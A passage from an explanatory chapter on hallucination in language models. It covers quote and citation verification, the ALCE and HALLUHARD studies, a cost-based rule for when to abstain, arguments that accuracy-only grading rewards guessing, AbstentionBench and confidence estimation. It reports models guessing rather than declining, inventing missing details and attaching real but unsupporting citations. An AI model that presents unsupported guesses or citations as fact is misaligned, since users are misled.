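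Exact matching also rejects harmless changes, such as a typing error that the model has corrected, so developers may want to accept close matches. That is risky because a short word can reverse a rule. The airline's real policy reads, "Customers cannot claim the bereavement fare after travelling." Changing "cannot" to "can" removes only three of its 61 characters, so a program that accepts anything at least 90% similar would approve the opposite of the policy. It is safer to number the sentences in the source and ask the model only for the numbers. The program then copies those sentences from the source, which makes misquotation impossible, though the model can still pick the wrong sentence.

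An accurate quotation can also mislead if it leaves out a condition stated elsewhere on the page. Suppose the airline's page says "Customers can claim the bereavement fare within 90 days of travelling" under the heading "Tickets issued before 1 March". A customer with a ticket issued in June asks how long she has to claim. The model quotes the sentence word for word, the program finds it on the page, and the answer, "You have 90 days to claim," follows from the quote. But the page doesn't support that answer, because the heading limits the rule to older tickets. Telling the model to rely only on its extracted quotes makes this error more likely, since the heading isn't among them.

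The system can catch the error if it tests the whole section instead of the quote alone. Given the heading, a rater should mark the page as insufficient for a question about a June ticket, and a verifier should reject the answer. So once the program finds a quote, it should pass the verifier the heading, the page's date and the surrounding paragraphs.

Even that may not be enough for some documents. Lexis+ AI could have backed its mistake about the struck-down Missouri law with a genuine quotation from the court's description of that law. The verifier might have needed the full decision to catch the mistake.

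### Scoring citations

A citation names a source without reproducing its words, so a string search can't check it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test of how well models cite. It has 3,000 questions, and a model must support its sentences by citing 100-word passages. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks the citations and produces two scores.

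Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. A sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work. A citation gets no credit if its sentence lacks full support. It also gets none if it is irrelevant, meaning that it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. (These are different measures from the precision and recall of a verifier, which concern its flags and the errors it finds.)

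Suppose an airline's assistant has three passages. Passage A says that customers cannot claim the bereavement fare after travelling, B lists the relatives the fare covers, and C is about delayed baggage. The assistant writes three sentences.

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bereavement fare covers the death of a parent. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
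| Customers cannot claim the fare after travelling. | A, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The airport taxes are refundable. | A | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Two of the four citations count, so citation precision is 50%. The baggage passage gets no credit because A supports the second sentence without it.

Researchers often combine the two scores into one. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses citation F1, the harmonic mean 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either score is low. In this example, it is 0.57.

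Requiring full support gives no credit for partial support. If the assistant had joined its last two sentences and cited A, the combined sentence would have scored zero for recall and the citation would also have scored zero, even though A supports half of the sentence. Checking atomic claims instead of whole sentences avoids this.

An answer can have a high citation score without being true or useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top-ranked passage and citing it, whether or not the passage answered the question. They therefore measured correctness separately. For one set of questions, they counted how many of the expected short answers appeared in the response. On that set, ChatGPT scored 40.4% for correctness and 73.6% for citation recall when given five passages. When the researchers had it write four responses and kept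 the one with the best citation recall, recall rose to 84.8% but correctness stayed at about 40%.

### Citations added after the answer

Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's research tool wrote its text first and found citations for it afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this approach by having ChatGPT answer from memory, then having a program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers were only slightly less often correct than answers written from passages (38.3% compared with 40.4%). However, citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, was 26.7% instead of 73.6%.

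The remaining 26.7% of sentences had full support from passages the model had never seen. Citation recall measures whether a source agrees with a sentence, so a good score doesn't prove that the model used the source.

Adding citations after an answer is written seems to do less harm if the model had the evidence while writing. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test on ALCE in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task add new ones. Citation recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, but precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%, so F1 barely changed. Answers from a second large model, Mixtral, also lost recall and gained precision. The low recall in the ChatGPT experiment therefore probably came mostly from writing without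 evidence, though the two experiments used different models and methods.

To find out whether a model used a source, researchers can change the source and ask again. If they remove the cited passage and get the same answer, the model didn't need it. They can also edit a detail, such as changing 90 days to 60. A model that relies on the passage will answer 60, while one that relies on memory will still answer 90. Researchers need to run each version several times because a model's answers vary. Removing a passage proves little if another passage states the same rule.

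In a related comparison, Joren and colleagues asked their questions without any passages and set aside those that a model could answer this way. The models still answered some of the remaining questions correctly when the retrieved evidence was insufficient. Passages can evidently help a model reach an answer that they don't contain, for example by clearing up an ambiguity in the question.

When a source changes, it starts to matter whether the model used it or answered from memory. A model answering from memory will keep giving the old answer while linking to a page that now contradicts it.

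### Real references, unsupported claims

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the citations much newer models gave in conversations existed and supported the models' claims. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' study. The research questions came from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, half of which were obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half well known (more than 1,000). The medical questions came from published clinical guidelines, and the coding questions covered Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

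After each of the first two replies, another model played the user and wrote a natural follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. Outside coding, every question came with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation fields and sampled five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per field. In coding, they judged all 600 replies.

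The automatic judge for the citation fields first uses one model to extract claims that come with a citation. Another model searches the web for evidence on each claim, rewording its query for up to five rounds and stopping when it has enough to decide. The system then downloads web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Finally, GPT-5-mini judges separately whether the reference exists as described and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate in these fields is therefore the share of cited claims that their own references don't support, and some of those claims may be true.

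Coding replies rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole reply and marks it as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

Two people independently checked the claims in ten replies to research questions, more than 120 in all. This took around ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of support verdicts. An older automatic checker that read only the short snippets in search results agreed with them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of support verdicts, so some of the judge's disagreements with them involve claims on which careful readers differ.

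The judge was very strict on some claims and too lenient on others. It rejected one reference for giving a page range of 637–644 instead of 637–645, and it is supposed to fail any claim that the source only partly supports. Because the same judge marked all the models, comparisons between them are more reliable than the exact rates. The rates also leave out claims that a model made without citing anything.

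These are the results for the two models that the researchers ran both with and without web search.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
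| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The average combines rates per reply for coding with rates per claim for the other fields. The largest gains were in research and medicine, where both models had done very badly without search.

With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. These increases are small enough to be chance. With search off, GPT-5.2's rate on law varied between 25.7% and 33.5% when only the amount of reasoning before answering changed, and more reasoning didn't consistently mean fewer errors. The safest reading is that search didn't help in these two cells, rather than that it did harm.

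Both models came out in late 2025, and later ones may well do better. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without search or extended reasoning, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months earlier. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same company.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted reference failures, where a claim's reference was missing or wrong, separately from content failures, where the source didn't support the claim's content. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

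These categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. That share fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Almost all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement on research questions therefore came from having fewer bad references.

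This kind of error is harder for a reader to notice than an invented reference, because the link opens and the title fits. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader would have to find that requirement in the SimpleQA paper to see the mistake.

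The researchers note that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many academic papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that can't open a paper may be able to confirm its title and authors but has to guess at the details. GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited far more encyclopedia-style sources. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing pages it could read. Its claims are better supported as a result, but a researcher who wants the original paper may be less satisfied.

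In the three citation fields, hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on. At each turn, a model receives the whole conversation as input and may copy its own earlier mistakes. On research questions without search, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 bad references from its first replies (20%), and Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%). In coding, the rates fell, probably because the conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing a particular function.

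The system could prevent some of this copying by looking up every reference after each reply and removing nonexistent ones from the conversation before the next turn. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. It also wouldn't catch real references attached to claims they don't support, because finding those requires reading the source.

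## Abstention: when declining is better than guessing

Checking references doesn't help when the fare pages don't cover a customer's question and the model never learned the answer. The system then has to guess or abstain. Abstaining avoids a hallucination but gives up any chance of a right answer, so developers need a rule for when to abstain. Most tests penalize a model for abstaining even when the rule calls for it, so developers also need tests that don't.

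### Declining, refusing and hedging

Abstaining for lack of knowledge or evidence is different from refusing a harmful request. An airline's assistant that won't explain how to forge a death certificate for a bereavement claim may have all the information it needs. If the airline records both cases as "refused", its staff can't tell from the logs whether they need to add fare pages.

Several responses fall between a full answer and an abstention. If a customer asks how long she has to claim, the assistant can hedge ("I think it's 90 days, but check the fare page"). It can ask when she bought her ticket. Or it can give a partial answer, listing the relatives the fare covers and saying it found nothing about deadlines. Asking is often best, because one more message may lead to a right answer.

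Researchers define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly, which can include expressing uncertainty or answering only part of the question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) puts partial answers in a separate category. One of its grading examples is a response with an admission of ignorance followed by two suggested names, one of them correct. This is graded as not attempted, so the response neither gains nor loses points.

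### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

and the system should answer when this is above zero. Now write the penalty as L = t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. The system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

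Here is the rule applied to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Decline |

A developer can also calculate the threshold from the costs, since t = L/(1 + L). Suppose an airline pays $5 whenever a human agent takes over a question, so a right answer from the assistant saves $5. If every wrong answer cost the $650.88 in damages that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, L would be about 130 and the threshold just over 99%. Most wrong answers never reach a tribunal, though. If one in 50 did, the average cost would be about $13, L would be 2.6 and the threshold 72%.

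The rule needs an estimate of p. A system can get one, for example, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the estimate is poor, even the right threshold will let through bad answers and block good ones.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models answer when they should decline because training text can't teach them every fact, the usual grading rewards guessing at the rest, and developers train models to score well under that grading. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

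A base model, which has learned only to predict text, makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. But it can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns if the date isn't in its training text.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with recognising valid ones. They turn a base model into a classifier that accepts a response if the model's probability of writing it exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong responses. They then imagine testing the classifier on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors, and prove that

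error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is very small. If the birthday is missing from the training text, the classifier can do little better than guess at random, which gives it an error rate close to one half. The model's error rate when writing is then close to 100%.

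The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrower sense than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many facts the training text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Seeing many species only once suggests that many others remain unseen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the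 same mix will concern people whose birthdays never appear. The model can only guess at those, so it should get roughly 20% of these further questions wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contains an earlier bound of this kind, which didn't cover questions put to a model or the option of declining. The newer version does. It holds with at least 99% probability:

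error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18% for a training set of 100 million examples. For one million examples, it is only about 8%, because the third term is large.

The theorem assumes error-free text, a single way of writing each fact, and questions that come from the same mix as the training examples. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect this to make errors more common, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The bound also doesn't explain why models often invent references, a well-known kind of hallucination. CVs, web pages and other papers mention most publications repeatedly, so few references should appear only once. The researchers suggest that neural networks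 are worse than databases at storing titles.

A system can look up rare facts, but Kalai and colleagues argue that searches sometimes fail, and that the usual grading then still rewards a guess.

That grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so L and the threshold are both zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore beats declining, even a random guess at a birthday, which is right one time in 365. The researchers reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chat messages from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance might score 3 or 4, and a fair answer containing a hallucination might score 5 or 6.

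*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by right answers, although it was wrong more than three times as often as GPT-5-mini. If a wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2.

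A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits some uses and not others. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. This makes the test fair, but they concede that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties and still guess when nobody states one.

Their claim that training follows grading has the least direct support. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by having each model answer every question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's score. When the questions stated the penalties, the method raised the scores. At zero penalty, though, they had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining, so that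 part of the comparison tests a different method.

The experiment shows that ordinary grading gives developers a reason to reject such a method, but not that any developer has done so. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it gets fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, so test accuracy evidently isn't the company's only criterion for releasing a model.

### Must a language model hallucinate?

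Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only calibrated models, although their title seems to support the view, argued by many people, that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, but decline to guess a birthday. The theorem applies to this system too, but implies only that its δ is large. The system replies "I don't know" far more often than a faithful imitation of the training text would.

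Computational difficulty doesn't make errors inevitable either, because a system can decline to answer. For example, no known program can quickly decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a system would make mistakes if it had to answer every such request.

Avoiding hallucination this way can leave many questions unanswered. The database and calculator would be useless to most customers, and a false entry in the database would still lead to a false answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

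OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models "can abstain when uncertain". Abstaining requires some way to detect uncertainty, which OpenAI notes can be easier for a model with less knowledge. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Fan and colleagues found something similar in *HALLUHARD*, where models tended to decline questions about invented items but guess about obscure real ones.

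### Scoring a model that may decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to penalise wrong answers. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A Gemini model then grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate two main measures:

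net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, so it leaves out right answers. Three invented models, each given 100 questions, show how far the two measures can differ.

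| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40/40 = 100% | 20 |
| Answers selectively | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 20% | 40 |
| Declines almost everything | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1/98 = 1% | 1 |

The third model has by far the lowest hallucination rate and is almost useless.

The net score also has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. That would lower the threshold from 50% to 33% and put more models above zero, so a model that declined everything would rank lower.

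Only three models scored above zero at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. By the formulas above, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had a hallucination rate of only 26% but got just 16% of the questions right, for a net score of about −6. No model led in all six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus was the best at law, GPT-5.1 at business and Grok 4 at health. GPT-5 generated and revised the questions, which could favour models from the same family.

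The top scores were much higher a year later. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. The summary includes only some of each model's figures, but the two formulas give approximate values for others.

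| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | about 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can't exceed 46. If c is the share of questions Argon got right, the share it got wrong is 0.04 × (1 − c). Therefore c − 0.04(1 − c) ≤ 0.46, which gives c ≤ 0.48, or about 0.49 allowing for rounding. Argon therefore answered at least 19 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1. A quiz app would do better with Fable 5.1. For an airline that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one, Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1, and Argon could be better still if the loss from a wrong answer is large enough.

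Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from 4.8 to 54 therefore doesn't measure progress on a fixed test, but the best models have clearly improved, since making the test harder can't explain higher scores. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the rise either. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found that average scores differed by only 0.2 points.

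Other tests are starting to penalise hallucination. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule reduces the reward for bluffing but doesn't give credit for declining to answer.

### Questions that nobody could answer

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of facts that a model could have learned. Often, though, a question can't be answered as asked. In one example from AbstentionBench, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say how much the dog weighs.

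Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. These cover six situations: the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the matter is subjective, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

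Researchers tested 20 models and focused on recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. It hardly improved with model size, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. When models did decline, they were usually right to. A small Llama model judged which responses were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

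Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models often invented one and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

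The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, part of the difficulty is getting a model to act on information it already has.

The reward is a likely cause. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues examined saved copies of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, after each stage of its training. Abstention improved in most situations while the model learned from example answers and from preferences between answers, but got worse after the stage with verifiable rewards. This is better evidence that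 grading shapes behaviour than Kalai and colleagues' experiment, though it comes from one family of models.

A system prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, but developers can add one now.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. In the latest AA-Omniscience results, some newer models decline far more readily when they lack a fact. AA-Omniscience questions include all the necessary details, so the results don't show whether those models notice when a question omits one, such as a dog's weight.

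### Rewarding abstention in training

The same scoring rule can serve as a training reward. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores 0.3 on average and declining scores 0, so training reinforces answering. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, answering averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training reinforces declining.

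A penalty for wrong answers can be too large. If a model gets 20% of questions right and loses 9 points for each wrong answer, answering everything earns an average of −7. Unless the model can tell which questions it will get right, it does best by declining them all. Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment answered so many questions wrongly that they scored below zero. Each would have scored higher by declining everything.

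Training examples also matter. Tülu 3 became worse at handling missing background when it learned from example answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that too few of those examples had missing details. They propose adding more such examples and including uncertain cases in reasoning training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, is about training models to reason about their own uncertainty.

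The experiments with stated penalties changed only the prompt, and AbstentionBench compared existing models, so neither measures how much a reward for declining would reduce hallucinations. But a released model can decline often and still follow instructions to guess. GPT-5-mini's share of declined questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. A developer could therefore use the same model in a quiz app and at an airline desk with different instructions.

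### The right answers lost

GPT-5-mini's two sets of results also show that declining to answer loses some right answers. When the model guessed freely, it got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right and 76.7% wrong. When allowed to decline, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Right answers fell by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so about one right answer was lost for every ten errors avoided. Declining is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

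Answering twice and declining when the answers disagree had a bigger drawback. Kalai and colleagues report each model's share of right answers and its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer, so the difference is the share of wrong answers. These results are for questions that didn't state a penalty.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
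| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

By abstaining, GPT-5 lost 7 percentage points of right answers and avoided 30 points of wrong ones, or about one right answer lost for every four wrong ones avoided. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 points and avoided 19, a ratio of about one to two. It had fewer errors to avoid because it made fewer to begin with. The share of questions it answered fell from 99% to 70%, while the share of its answers that were right rose from 72% to 87%.

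The method is worth using with Gemini if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The airline in the earlier example, with an L of 2.6, would benefit substantially, although it would have to pay agents to handle many more questions. A quiz app where wrong answers do no harm would lose right answers and gain nothing in return.

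## Confidence: estimating when an answer is likely to be wrong

To apply the rule for declining, a system has to estimate p, the chance that an answer is right, from signals it can observe.

### Signals a system can use

A model computes a probability for each token it writes, so these probabilities can be used to estimate confidence as soon as the answer is finished. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get very low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Differences in wording are harder to correct for. A model may be certain of a 90-day rule but equally likely to write "You have 90 days" or "Claims close after 90 days". Each sentence then gets at most half the probability, so the model looks unsure of the rule even though only the wording varies.

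A developer can also ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. This works with any model, but the stated probability is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

In a method called P(True), the system has the model write several answers, then shows it the list and prompts it to choose whether its leading answer is (a) true or (b) false. The system uses the probability the model gives to "a" as the confidence score.

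Agreement among repeated answers is another signal, which Kalai and colleagues used in its simplest form, with two answers.

Finally, a developer can estimate confidence from the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of its network produces as it processes text. The developer records the activations for questions with known answers and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether the model answered correctly.

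| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | Several more answers and one more query |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | Several more answers and a comparison |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals | Almost none, once trained on graded answers |

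Companies that sell access to their models often withhold everything except the text, which leaves developers with stated confidence and agreement.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning, rather than in wording. The method is meant to catch arbitrary wrong answers, which change with the random choices a model makes as it writes. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one.

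The system asks the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each follows from the other. "90 days" and "You have 90 days to claim" belong together when both answer the same question. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to claim a bereavement fare. Five of the ten answers might give her 90 days, three might give her 30, and two might say that she can't claim after travelling. The table compares this split with others.

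| How the ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 agree | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 | 1.03 |
| 10 different answers | 10 × 0.1 × 2.303 | 2.30 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the system would answer in the 9/1 case and decline in the 5/3/2 case. This version needs only the text of the answers, while the full version also weights each answer by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

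They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. They supplied no supporting passages. For each question, they also generated one answer with very little randomness and checked how well each signal predicted whether it was wrong.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy calculated from wordings 0.691, and a classifier on activations 0.687. Even semantic entropy ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its gap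 with semantic entropy may be smaller for today's much larger models.

Some mistakes came from how the system grouped answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the system put them in separate groups because the year alone doesn't imply the exact date. It therefore treated the model as uncertain.

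Longer answers need to be checked claim by claim, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

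If the model learned the 90-day rule from old web pages and repeats it all ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave a correct answer every time. Retrieving last year's fare page before every attempt would produce the same result. Drawing more samples can't help, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address systematic errors.

Kim and colleagues tested newer detectors on persistent errors, which no rewording of the question corrects. They call these errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the errors that rewording can correct. When the prompt allowed the models to say "I don't know", most persistent errors became admissions of uncertainty. The detectors missed 50% of the persistent errors that remained, though results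 varied widely between methods.

Signals from activations detected persistent errors best, and stated confidence detected them worst. In this study, a persistent error could be a different wrong answer each time, so ten identical wrong answers are harder to detect. A system with access only to the text needs outside evidence, such as the current fare page, to catch them.

### Calibration and discrimination

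A confidence signal is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A signal can have either property without the other.

Here are two invented assistants, each of which gets 70 of 100 questions right.

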